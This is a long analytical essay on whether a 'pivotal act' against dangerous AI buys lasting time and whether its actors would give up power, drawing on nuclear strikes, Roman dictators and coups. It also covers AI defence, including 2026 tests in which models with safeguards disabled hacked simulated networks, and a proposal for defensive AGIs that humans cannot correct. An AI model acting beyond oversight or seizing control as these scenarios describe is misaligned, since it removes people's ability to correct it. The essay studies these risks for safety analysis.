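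If safety takes thirty years and each act holds for ten, the world needs three acts. If the group behind each act has an 80% chance of giving up its power afterwards, there is about a 49% chance that at least one group keeps it. The alternative is a single act followed by twenty years of policing by what is effectively a standing institution.

Participants in the discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* (2022) made this comparison without the symbols. One complained that people stretch the term "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. Another answered that a delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for using it. If a second plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as it turns out to be needed. This participant preferred acts that create an open-ended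 delay, because plans that count on doing something very new within a fixed number of years often go wrong. A third usually had in mind a ten-year delay spent solving alignment.

Simple arithmetic justifies the distrust of fixed periods. Suppose the work on safety takes ten years on average, with the same chance of finishing in each year. The chance that it is still unfinished after L years is then e^(−L/10). An act that holds for exactly ten years falls short 37% of the time. It has to hold for thirty years to bring this below 5%. Research doesn't proceed at a constant rate, but anyone who plans an act to match their best guess of how long the work will take has a fair chance of having to do more.

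Estimates of L are just as rough. One reader of Herd's post thought a country trying to make advanced chips by itself might need decades to catch up, because the crucial tools come from many different countries. The proposed international agreement on superintelligence suggests a decade or more for a country left without chips or a supply chain. Herd was doubtful, since he thought the world probably already had enough chips to build AGI once somebody improved the algorithms.

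Better algorithms matter because they let people do more with whatever the act missed. Suppose that the largest hidden stock of chips has a fraction s of the computing power that a dangerous AI would need today, and that algorithms become ten times as efficient every k years. Without any new chips, the stock becomes sufficient after:

L = k × log₁₀(1/s)

The commenter who proposed the certificates, and who thought Herd overrated algorithms, estimated that efficiency had improved perhaps tenfold since 2017, which in 2024 meant a k of about seven years. If the hidden stock were a thousandth of what was needed, the act would hold for 21 years. If AI speeds up the research so that k is only two years, it would hold for six. Cutting the hidden stock from a hundredth to a thousandth of what is needed adds no more time than cutting it from a tenth to a hundredth, although finding the last chips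 is presumably far harder. The act might hold for longer if algorithms improved more slowly after it, which is possible because researchers would have few chips left for experiments.

Algorithmic progress also affects how intrusive the policing has to be. The commenter thought that a pause of decades would require the locked chips, a halt to hardware progress, and surveillance of only the most advanced chip manufacturing, which means watching a fairly small number of factories. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to watch older factories as well, and perhaps ordinary data centres. An act that is supposed to need only light supervision afterwards could need more of it every year.

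One participant in the 2022 discussion objected to thinking in terms of acts at all. Commandos who stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down safely would have prevented the disaster, the participant argued, but nuclear plants stay safe mainly because of many layers of precaution, most of them dull. The reply was that AGI is a new event with its own dynamics, and that a rule of thumb about complex systems could get everybody killed in the one case where it doesn't hold. This is a fair defense of the need for an act, but it does little to show that nothing more would be needed afterward, since the plant would still have needed a competent crew after the shutdown.

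### Pressure from inside

Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) that an act could hold off every rival forever and still give people little time. For the sake of argument, he assumes that a limited AI permanently removes the threat from competing projects, keeps everybody calm and sane, and guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. The AI has also uploaded the people in charge, who are researchers who have been enhancing their own intelligence. They can launch a "sovereign" AI, which acts on its own goals without taking orders, by majority vote. They can also take the vote away from members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

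The group originally plans to take as long as it likes before launching a sovereign AI. Then the newest and cleverest generation notices that its enhancement has changed its values. The others could discover this at any moment and disenfranchise it, so it can only influence the sovereign AI if one is launched soon. It therefore campaigns, probably very persuasively, for a popular proposal that nobody has properly examined.

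Such a proposal might have a terrible flaw. Cederborg gives the example of a published design for an AI that would act on everyone's wishes through a kind of parliament. The design gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and nobody noticed for years.

In Cederborg's second version, ordinary people control the limited AI, and nobody needs to be mad, deceived or especially ambitious. It seems a good deal more likely than the elaborate story about enhanced researchers. A sovereign AI needs two thirds of the votes in a referendum. One group has enough support now, but a minority with other values grows every year. If the group has 70% of the vote and loses one percentage point a year, it has a little over three years to get its way permanently.

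A decisive act therefore gains time only until it stops holding off rivals or until one faction of those sharing control rushes to settle who keeps it, whichever comes first. In the first case, somebody has to resume the policing. In the second, a faction may launch an AI that makes its advantage permanent, which is about as entrenched as power can get. Giving control to a wide public avoids rule by a clique, but it doesn't remove the pressure on factions to act first.

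One reader objected that something that doesn't buy ample time isn't a pivotal act. Another pointed to Arbital's own example of uploaded researchers, whose copying counts as pivotal even though they might fail to solve alignment. Cederborg still dropped the term from his title. A third reader observed that nobody may be able to know in advance whether an act will be pivotal. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make the first premise true by definition by reserving the term for acts that need no follow-up, because the people deciding whether to carry out an act won't know whether it qualifies.

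### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Nobody has ever destroyed the world's AI chips, so the nearest evidence on L comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, in which one side tried to destroy another's equipment to stop it from building something dangerous.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that was not yet running, and destroyed it in less than two minutes. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said the strike had delayed Iraq's weapons programme by as much as fifteen years. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argues that the strike caused no substantial delay.

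His main reason is that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. A bomb needs at least five kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of the reactor's potential yearly output ranged from one kilogram, according to the CIA, to eight, according to Israel. The US Congressional Research Service thought that making enough for one warhead would most likely have taken ten to thirty years, even if Iraq had evaded every inspection. Iraq probably could not have evaded them. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site who filed daily reports. If they had reported a diversion, France could have cut off the fuel.

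According to Reiter, Saddam Hussein put more resources into the programme after the attack and moved it out of international view. Drawing on newer Iraqi sources, Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. Reiter, however, dates Saddam's order to build a weapon to December 1979, before the attack. Braut-Hegghammer also finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite this and gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons a decade later.

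On this account, L was roughly ten years, because the danger had returned by 1991. The time gained compared with leaving the reactor alone is a separate quantity, and may have been zero or negative.

Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official quoted by Reiter, defends the strike by arguing that a temporary setback was enough. Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War came in 1991, and sanctions and inspections afterwards kept it from getting one. If Pollack is right, the strike worked because the delay lasted just about long enough for a standing inspection regime to take over. That regime was imposed on Iraq after it lost the war.

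The 1981 raid was also one act in a series. Reiter reports that Israeli agents had already blown up reactor parts at a French plant in 1979 and planted a false patent to mislead Arab researchers, and that they may have murdered several engineers.

In June 2025, in a more recent and much larger attack, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites for twelve days. They destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except, possibly, one at Isfahan, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

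According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA also can't establish the present size or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, and its estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from the day the bombing started. Any figure for how far the strikes set Iran back would be largely a guess, because it depends on what happened to this uranium and to the Isfahan plant.

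The attackers did not consider the matter settled, and on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the first campaign, they went to war with Iran again. Nuclear facilities were again among the targets, but the attackers also had other aims, including killing Iran's leaders, so the second war doesn't prove that the first campaign failed to stop the nuclear programme. A ceasefire began in April, and fighting resumed in July.

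In November, Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It still had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The United States helped bomb the sites and is still trying to find out what is left.

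In both Iraq and Iran, the act damaged a milder form of standing monitoring that was already in place or about to begin. The Harvard Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may halt a programme for a while, but can also drive it underground and give the attackers a false sense of security. Two countries are a small sample, and both were already hostile to the attackers, but these cases give little support to the idea that destroying equipment ends a programme permanently.

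### Where chips differ from reactors

A worldwide act against AI chips might last longer than an air strike on one country. Iraq could buy equipment abroad after the 1981 strike, but after a successful global act there would be no sellers. Advanced chips also depend on an unusually long and specialised chain of suppliers. And an AI that can find every GPU on Earth could presumably find hidden factories better than Israeli or American intelligence did.

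Other differences make the act less durable. A bomb needs some minimum amount of plutonium, and a country that hides two kilograms still has two kilograms ten years later. But the computing power needed for a given AI keeps falling, so a hidden stock of chips becomes more dangerous every year. Algorithms and trained models are also files, so people can copy them and hide them far more easily than uranium. The act would also have to remain effective against everyone, not just one government whose sites are mostly known.

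The motives of the targeted governments may matter most. Saddam Hussein had no reason to think that an Iraqi bomb would destroy Iraq, and being attacked probably made him want one more. An AI that escapes control would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. If an act, or the explanation that came with it, convinced governments of this, many would not want to rebuild, and L could be very long without any policing. Otherwise, they would see a rival that had destroyed their industry and kept the only powerful AI for itself, and they would have a stronger reason to build their own than Iraq ever had to build a bomb.

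## Whether those who act give up their power afterwards

Even if a decisive act works and its effect lasts, so that nobody has to repeat it or police the world afterwards, the people who carried it out may keep their power. In the simple model above, q is the chance that they give it up, set at 80% only as an illustration. The closest evidence on q comes from people who took over a government in an emergency or by force and promised to give it back.

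### What the group still has

Residual capability is the power that those who carried out a decisive act still have once it is over. After something like burning the world's chips, they would keep the trained AI model and the computers that run it. They would also have a long lead over everyone else, and they would know how to build such a system and where other people's computers are vulnerable. People everywhere would be afraid that the group might act again.

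The computers are the easiest part to give up convincingly, because they are bulky, use a lot of electricity and could be destroyed in front of foreign inspectors. Showing that the group has no others is much harder. South Africa managed something similar with nuclear weapons. It dismantled the six it had built, admitted this in 1993 and opened its production records to the IAEA, which found no sign that anything was missing. The same agency cannot find Iran's uranium stockpile today. South Africa was easier to verify because it wanted inspectors to believe it and had made its uranium slowly, in plants that kept records.

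The group can delete a copy of the trained model in public, but nobody can prove that it was the last one. A hidden copy is harmless without computers to run it, so destroying the computers also disables the model for a time. After a chip-burning act, the group could therefore give up its power most convincingly by burning its own chips last. It would then have no protection against angry governments and no way to stop whoever rebuilt first.

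The group that acted cannot erase its methods from the memories of fifty engineers. It could give up its lead by publishing the methods, but this would bring back the danger that the act had removed. Sharing them with a few governments that distrust one another seems better, since each would have some ability to resist the others, but the methods could then leak from more places.

People may still fear a second act after the group has given up the AI it used. If they suspect that the group kept a copy, they will defer to it almost as much as if it had. A group that really has disarmed cannot easily dispel this suspicion, and one that enjoys the deference has a reason to leave some doubt.

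### Why a promise to step down is weak

Political scientists have studied a closely related difficulty in explaining wars. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer. He finds essentially two reasons. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which states may be unable to credibly commit to a bargain because one side would later gain by breaking it and nobody could stop it.

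*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both reasons to the period before one state builds superintelligence. In its imaginary example, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville. If we add our own numbers, so that the disputed territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by going to war, fighting is worth 70 to Strongland and 10 to Weakville. Both would therefore accept any split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90. But if Strongland will have an AI next year that guarantees victory without losses, it could promise to leave Weakville 20 and then take everything. Weakville gets 10 on average by fighting now and probably nothing by waiting, so it may well fight, although both sides would be better off if Strongland could bind itself to its promise.

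Robert Powell (2006) traces Fearon's three kinds of commitment problem to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A decisive act would be an extreme case of such a shift. The group can't credibly promise beforehand to step down, because nobody could make it do so afterwards. Stepping down would be a second shift, this time against the group, and the governments that regained power couldn't credibly promise to leave its members alone.

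A group's sincere promise to give up power doesn't reassure others much, because a group that meant to rule would promise the same thing. Fearon shows in a simple bargaining model that the other side learns nothing from a statement if making it carries no penalty and everyone would want to make it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders expected bluster from St Petersburg and largely discounted the warning. To be informative, a signal has to require enough sacrifice that someone with other intentions might not send it. Destroying computers under inspection would qualify, as would giving a rival government the power to switch them off, but a founding charter full of good intentions would not.

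The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on this problem in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). A ruling elite facing a revolution can promise to tax itself and share the money, but it will have little reason to keep paying once the crowds go home. People who foresee this won't settle for the promise. The vote is worth more to them because it changes who will set taxes after the threat of revolution has passed.

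If the theory carries over, outsiders would have to secure a share of control before the act, while they could still bargain for it. But a group planning to destroy other countries' chips has a strong reason to keep the plan secret until it is too late to bargain. This problem is much smaller if several governments carry out the act together, since each can refuse to take part until it has a share of control.

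### Making it safe to leave

People who have broken many laws and made powerful enemies may want to retire and still not dare to. Let S be the value they place on a safe retirement, K the value of keeping power and R the value of a retirement that ends in prison or worse. If p is the chance of punishment, they gain by leaving only when:

p < (S − K) / (S − R)

Suppose the people who acted value a safe retirement at 100, power at 60 and prison at −300. They prefer retirement to power, but they will stay if they think the chance of prison after leaving is more than 10%. An amnesty that lowers that chance from 30% to 5% would persuade them to leave. So would an offer that replaces prison with comfortable exile as the worst outcome. If they value exile at zero, they will leave as long as the chance of it is below 40%.

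Some coup leaders have bargained for immunity before giving up power. Goemans (2014) points out in *A coup for democracy?* that General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010, held elections only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. Argentina's generals granted themselves an amnesty in September 1983, shortly before giving up power, but the new elected congress annulled it within weeks of the handover. In 1985, a court sentenced two of them to life in prison.

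An amnesty for the people behind a decisive act would be only as reliable as whoever enforced it. They could enforce it themselves by keeping the AI system they had used, but then they wouldn't have given up much power. If they destroyed the system, they would depend on the goodwill of governments they had just humiliated. In principle they could keep enough power to protect themselves but too little to rule anyone. A general with a loyal regiment can do this, but it is less clear that it works with AI, because a system able to protect fifty people from every government on Earth might also be able to coerce those governments.

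Outsiders' reactions also affect the choice. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* indicates that coup leaders tend to turn to authoritarian rule to survive when foreign governments and organisations condemn them, but have an incentive to hold elections when democratic outsiders support them. So governments might do best to thank the group, pardon it and give it a comfortable place to live. Many people would find this hard to accept, and it could encourage the next group to try something similar.

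### What the plan does to the planners

A plan to carry out such an act also influences who joins the group and who stays. Andrew Critch's 2022 essay against AI developers planning pivotal acts is mostly about the damage the plan does before anyone carries it out. He argues that such a project has to recruit people who will tolerate a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and that other institutions then become reluctant to work with it. As the project grows, its members no longer all know one another, and they begin to suspect colleagues who voice ordinary doubts. If it ever gets a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use the system before competitors can intervene.

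People who leave also talk, and rival developers learn that someone is prepared to destroy their property. These developers then race harder, take more risks and perhaps fear for their physical safety.

Critch accepts that one careless project could kill everyone, but he denies that the first careful developer must therefore stop the others by force. Long before the developer could do so, he argues, it would probably have other surprising abilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they could help bring in regulation. Critch also agrees that humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

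One reader replied that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulating it. Banning it should also be easier, since everyone knows what a plague is and no great fortune depends on the experiments. The reader thought that aiming for a unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than aiming for a joint one, even after accounting for how others would react, and that this outweighed everything else. Critch answered that no project could reach the point of acting without causing a great deal of fear.

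The estimate of several orders of magnitude is a guess, and another commenter gave reasons to doubt that acting alone is so easy. An AI that designed chip-destroying nanomachines would still need someone to build the factory, order parts that take months to arrive, and fix whatever went wrong. This would cost billions, and some of the technicians would talk to outsiders. The commenter also cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that two states apparently built to attack Iran's centrifuges. It was designed for that one known target, and it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges. If this is right, a lone laboratory is unlikely to succeed, and a government or a giant company would more probably hold power afterwards.

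Critch's argument and the reader's reply both make a handover look less likely. If Critch is right, the people still on the project when it succeeds will be those most comfortable with treating everyone else as an opponent. They will probably expect revenge, which raises p, and many of the colleagues who would have insisted on stepping down will have resigned. If the reader is right, any successful act will most likely be unilateral, so the power will belong to people who didn't need anyone else's consent to get it. That is a poor way to choose rulers, though a unilateral plan might still be worth it to prevent extinction.

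Another participant hoped to avoid these effects by having no such project. They argued that decent people who happened to find themselves with an AI of this kind should use it, but that nobody should found an organisation for the purpose. Such people might well be more trustworthy, but they would have prepared no inspectors, no amnesty and nobody to hand power over to afterwards. According to a further comment, the more technical ability a group has, the less political ability it needs, and vice versa. A coalition with weaker AI would have to persuade many more people beforehand, and would still need many of them afterwards.

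### Rome's dictators

Dictators in the Roman Republic were supposed to take extraordinary power, deal with an emergency and leave office. On the senate's advice, a consul named a dictator for a particular task and for no more than six months. In Livy's history, senators found Cincinnatus working on his small farm in 458 BC and asked him to rescue a surrounded army. He did so and resigned on the sixteenth day. The story is partly legend, but Romans appointed dozens of dictators over roughly three centuries, often for routine jobs such as holding elections. As far as anyone knows, these dictators gave up the office as expected.

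Roman dictators found it easier to give up power because leaving was safe and staying would have been difficult. A man who resigned kept his reputation and could hold office again. A dictator who tried to stay would have had to contend with the consuls and the senate, which were still in place, and with soldiers who were citizens and wanted to go home after the campaign.

These conditions no longer held by 82 BC, when Sulla won a civil war with an army loyal to him personally. He became dictator with no time limit, to write laws and settle the state, and he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. He resigned within about three years. The historian Appian describes him dismissing his guards and walking about the forum as a private citizen. This is probably the best historical example of someone giving up nearly absolute power when nobody could have forced him to.

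Sulla could safely give up his office because he kept much of the power behind it. Appian counts 120,000 former soldiers across Italy who owed him land and money, and 10,000 slaves he had freed, who lived in Rome and bore his name. Many of the people with most reason to take revenge were dead. Appian also says that a young man followed Sulla home shouting insults, and that Sulla remarked that this would stop the next man from giving up such power.

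In 49 BC Julius Caesar faced giving up his command while his enemies talked of prosecuting him, and he invaded Italy instead. Historians disagree about how serious the threat of a trial was, but his own side cited it. He was dictator for eleven days, and was later appointed for a year, then for ten years, and in early 44 BC for life. According to Suetonius, he said that Sulla had not known his ABC when he resigned. Senators stabbed Caesar to death on 15 March, but this did not restore the republic, because his heir and his generals inherited his armies.

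Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator has a commission from an existing authority and suspends the law to save the existing order. A sovereign dictator abolishes that order to make way for a new one, and claims to act for the people who will live under it. Cincinnatus fits the first description. Sulla and Caesar also held the title of dictator but come much closer to the second. The distinction is useful here because a commissarial dictator's job has a recognisable end and the authorities who appointed him are still there to take over, whereas a sovereign dictator decides for himself when the new order is ready.

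A group that destroyed the world's chips would have no authorization from anyone. It also couldn't simply restore the old order, because anyone with enough chips could then build a dangerous AI. But it might change only that part of the old order and leave every government, court and parliament in place, so that there would be institutions to hand power to. Alternatively, a group of states could authorize the act and set a deadline for giving up power, which would be closer to the Roman dictatorship. The deadline would still be hard to enforce. A Roman dictator who refused to step down had to persuade an army to stay with him, but a group whose AI does its fighting may not need the loyalty of soldiers.

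### What soldiers do after coups

Coups provide far more cases than Rome does. Soldiers who overthrow a government usually say they will soon return power to civilians, and some do. In their 2014 article "Coups and Democracy", the political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans compared coups before and after the end of the Cold War. Before the Cold War ended, countries that had a coup tended to stay undemocratic for the foreseeable future. Afterwards, most countries that had a coup soon held competitive elections, as The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012) reported from an earlier version of the work.

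Goemans attributes much of the change to foreign aid. After Soviet aid ended, the European Union and later the United States withheld aid from coup leaders who did not hold elections, and poor countries had no other donor. He adds that plotters who expected to lose the election afterwards had less reason to attempt a coup, so there were fewer coups, and a larger share were attempted by people whose views were close to the average voter's.

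In *Are coups good for democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues defend a gloomier view of coups against a critic, Michael Miller. Their data cover 285 dictatorships from 1950 to 2015. They leave out coups against democracies because democracies tend to recover quickly, so including them would make coups look better than they are. The most common result of a successful coup was a new dictatorship, in 56% of cases during the Cold War and 50% after it. When they compared each dictatorship with itself over time, a recent coup clearly raised the chance that another dictatorship would replace it, but the association with democracy was not statistically significant. Miller instead compared each country with itself across all its dictatorships, and part of the dispute is about which comparison is better.

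The dispute has limited bearing on q. The regressions estimate whether a coup makes democracy likelier than it would have been without one, but q concerns how often people who have seized power give it up, and the raw shares are more useful for that.

Sebastian Elischer and Justin Hoyle also examined whether juntas left executive power and stayed out of the elections that followed. Elischer summarises this work in *Military coups in Africa*, published in The Conversation. Jonathan Powell's *The Return of Military Regimes* (2024) cites an earlier count of how often countries were democracies three years after a coup. Yekple and Mitkov's *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (2026) reviews the recent African cases.

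| Source | Coups covered | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Monkey Cage, on Goemans and Marinov | After 1991 | Competitive elections within five years | Two thirds |
| Derpanopoulos and colleagues | Against dictatorships, 1950–1989 | Democracy within two years | 14% |
| Derpanopoulos and colleagues | Against dictatorships, 1990–2015 | Democracy within two years | 40% |
| The Conversation | 32 post-coup periods, from 1989 | Junta withdrew from executive power | Half |
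| Powell | 1990–2017 | Democracy within three years | As many as half |
| Yekple and Mitkov | Eleven in Africa, 2020–2025 | Return to civilian rule | None |

The highest figure counts elections, which do not necessarily transfer power. Elischer's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies* lists eleven countries where soldiers took power between 1992 and 2017 and entrenched themselves while holding multiparty elections. In Thailand, for example, the junta formed its own party, and the electoral commission changed the formula for allocating seats after people had voted. When Elischer wrote, the military had lost its political influence in only one of them, Gambia, after 22 years. The leader of Fiji's 2006 coup has since lost office too, after an election in 2022.

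The fall to zero is recent. Between 2002 and 2020, African coup leaders took a median of 22 days to transfer power, according to figures that Yekple and Mitkov cite. Powell notes that some of those soldiers kept their influence or later ran for president, but they seemed to think they had to leave office first. Since 2021, coup leaders have not even appointed a friendly civilian as a figurehead. In Guinea, Mamadi Doumbouya promised in 2021 to return power to civilians. He was elected president in December 2025 with more than 86% of the vote, with no campaign and none of the large opposition parties on the ballot, according to allAfrica's *Guinée* (2026).

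In surveys of African publics that Yekple and Mitkov analyse, 54% of people would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power, but most of those who support one want the soldiers to hand over to elected civilians and return to barracks. A frightened public might likewise welcome a decisive act against dangerous AI on the condition that those who act give up their power afterwards, but it would be no better able to enforce that condition.

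### A group with few followers

Researchers disagree about why juntas leave. Goemans stresses aid, while Elischer and Hoyle found that dependence on aid had no discernible influence. In the cases they studied, the attitude of other soldiers mattered most. If a coup served the interests of the armed forces as a whole, the junta could count on their support and was more likely to stay. Otherwise it tended to meet resistance from within the armed forces and withdraw. Protest by civil society groups also helped bring about withdrawal, as in Egypt after 2011. Powell and Chacha (2017), in *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization*, argue that economic ties with other countries give coup leaders a reason to return power quickly.

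In all these explanations, the junta depends on other people, such as soldiers, donors, trading partners or a public whose obedience keeps the country running. A group that relies on AI instead of human followers may need hardly any of them. Its members could still fall out, and it would still need food and electricity, but foreign threats to suspend aid would not worry it much. The filter that Goemans describes would also disappear, because plotters who don't expect to be forced to hold an election would not be deterred by the prospect of losing one.

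The group's motives may make it more likely than a junta to give up power. Officers often seize a government because they want to run it, or to protect the army's budget and privileges. People who act to prevent extinction might not want to run anything, and some would be relieved to stop. But the group would be small, so the outcome would depend heavily on the character of a few people, and the chance of a handover could be much higher or lower than for an average junta. The record of coup leaders' promises is a reason to be cautious about trusting the group's promise to step down, even if its members mean it.

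Over fifty years, an institution with a 1% yearly chance of capture and no lawful way to close has a 39% chance of leaving lasting, unchecked power. A single act does better only if q, the chance that those who act give up their power afterwards, is above about 61%. The share of post-Cold War coups that led to elections only just reaches this threshold, and the shares that led to democracy or to the junta's withdrawal fall below it. If q were 50%, the act would leave such power in half of all cases. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to the act, since most juntas that stay lose power eventually.

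To make it more likely that it gives up its power afterwards, a group would have to give up sole control before the act. It could, for example, divide the means of running the AI among several governments, so that no single party could use it again. The governments could still agree to use it together, but the group's members could no longer decide on their own to keep their power.

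## Whether defence by AI services needs a permanent coercive institution

Governments that share control of an AI, so that none can use it alone, already have something close to a standing institution. The argument's second premise is that defence by AI services also needs a standing institution, one that is permanent and able to coerce. This is much truer of some kinds of defence than of others. People use "defence" for both repairing a flaw in a web server, which doesn't involve giving anyone orders, and seizing a data centre, which clearly does.

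### Three kinds of defence

Hardening makes targets difficult to harm, for example by repairing software or filtering the air in public buildings. Detection identifies who is building or running something dangerous, and forcible prevention stops them whether or not they agree. Enforcement combines detection and forcible prevention.

| | Who acts on whom | Does it need coercion? | Must one body do it? | Can it stop? |
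|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Owners and suppliers, on their own systems | Rarely | No | No, but it becomes routine maintenance |
| Detection | Companies or inspectors, on people who build and use AI | Where people refuse access | No, but gaps between bodies are dangerous | Yes, once there is nothing dangerous left to find |
| Forcible prevention | Officials, on developers who won't comply | Always | No, unless a state is itself the offender | Yes, once a dangerous AI could no longer do catastrophic harm |

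Hardening is sometimes compulsory. Attackers often use one badly maintained machine to reach others, so a state may require owners to install repairs, much as it requires landlords to install fire doors. This is coercion, but an ordinary inspector who can issue fines is enough to enforce it. Hardening also never ends, because people keep writing software with new flaws, but this permanent work entrenches hardly anyone, since those who do it can't overrule anybody else. The main exception is whoever collects the flaws before they are repaired, because they could use that list to plan attacks.

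Most of the preparation in Drexler's plan is hardening, and the ongoing surveillance is detection, but the ongoing "security measures" could be almost anything. He hopes that well-designed interventions could be milder than crude ones, and "optimized for situation-dependent acceptability conditioned on global effectiveness". The designers would first rule out whatever wouldn't work worldwide, then choose what people mind least from the rest. If only harsh measures work, they would choose a harsh one. How much coercion the plan needs is therefore a technical question that nobody can answer until the design contest has taken place.

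One body might not have to do all this. In section 34, Drexler allows for either one dominant AI developer or many. He adds that policymakers might want to concentrate capabilities so that somebody can control them, or to divide complementary capabilities among organisations that would then depend on one another and could see what the others were doing. He is discussing AI development and doesn't extend the idea to security services, but the same division might work there, with one organisation running the satellites and another the inspectors.

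### Why good AI might not stop bad AI

Drexler expects any single AI to exist alongside many others of similar ability, whose combined capacity is far greater than its own, so a rogue system would be badly outnumbered. People could also have AI systems check and compete with one another, which would make it hard for them to collude.

Byrnes doubts that good AIs could stop a bad one just by outnumbering it, because attack may be much easier than defence. Someone who releases an engineered virus needs only one design that works, but the defenders have to protect billions of people against designs they haven't seen. If defence takes a thousand times as much effort as attack, good AIs that outnumber the bad one a hundred to one would still lose.

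Byrnes has other reasons for pessimism. People may not trust well-behaved AIs enough to let them do what defence requires. The defenders may lack resources, and some dangerous AIs may be impossible to stop once they exist, in which case somebody would have to prevent them from being built. He thinks the usual remedies, such as better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society, are unlikely to solve these problems.

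He thinks only drastic measures would remain. One is to forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI. Another is to build friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct and have them provide the defence. This needs no human institution, but people couldn't dismiss these AGIs as they might one day dismiss a police force. A third is to set up a massive defence system after an AI has caused a catastrophe, when people would presumably put up with much more.

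Byrnes doesn't expect any of these measures to happen easily, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are difficult to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively, and a measure carried out imperfectly could be disastrous. If he is right about the reluctance, the people who end up enforcing these measures may be those with the fewest scruples.

His argument supports the second premise only as far as its assumption about attack and defence holds. If attack stays a thousand times easier, hardening is nearly useless and defence depends almost entirely on force. If the ratio is closer to even, the numerical advantage Drexler describes starts to matter. The distrust could fade as people gain experience of AI defenders, whatever the ratio is.

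### Attack and defence in 2026

The best evidence on this ratio comes from computer security, where AI systems already do both jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model got through one for the first time, but the network was small and weakly defended. The institute then built harder ones with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cyber defence agency.

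According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a company network built around an analysis of likely threats, with a reviewed security design and no planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

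The attackers had several advantages. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup mistake gave the models a head start, and no security staff were watching the network. The missing staff matter most for the second premise, because with no detection and nobody to remove an intruder, Zero Energy came close to testing hardening alone. Hardening stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but failed against both Astra models.

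However, only the attacker in this test had an AI this strong. In Drexler's design contest the defenders would have one too, and they could let it attack the network a thousand times and repair whatever it found before anyone relied on the result. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about networks as careful people build them today, but little about networks that AI has hardened.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for security risks, tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top class, "Elite". This suggests that very good hardening still works, though the rise from 17% to 39% between two models doesn't suggest that it will keep working without a lot of improvement.

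Outside the laboratory, the balance between attack and defence shifted during the autumn. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by September software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, still expected attacks to grow, because defenders couldn't use AI as freely as attackers could. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack poses technical problems and defence political ones. A defender's AI, unlike an attacker's, needs permission to change a hospital's computers, and somebody has to answer for it if the change stops the scanners working. Byrnes makes a similar point about trust.

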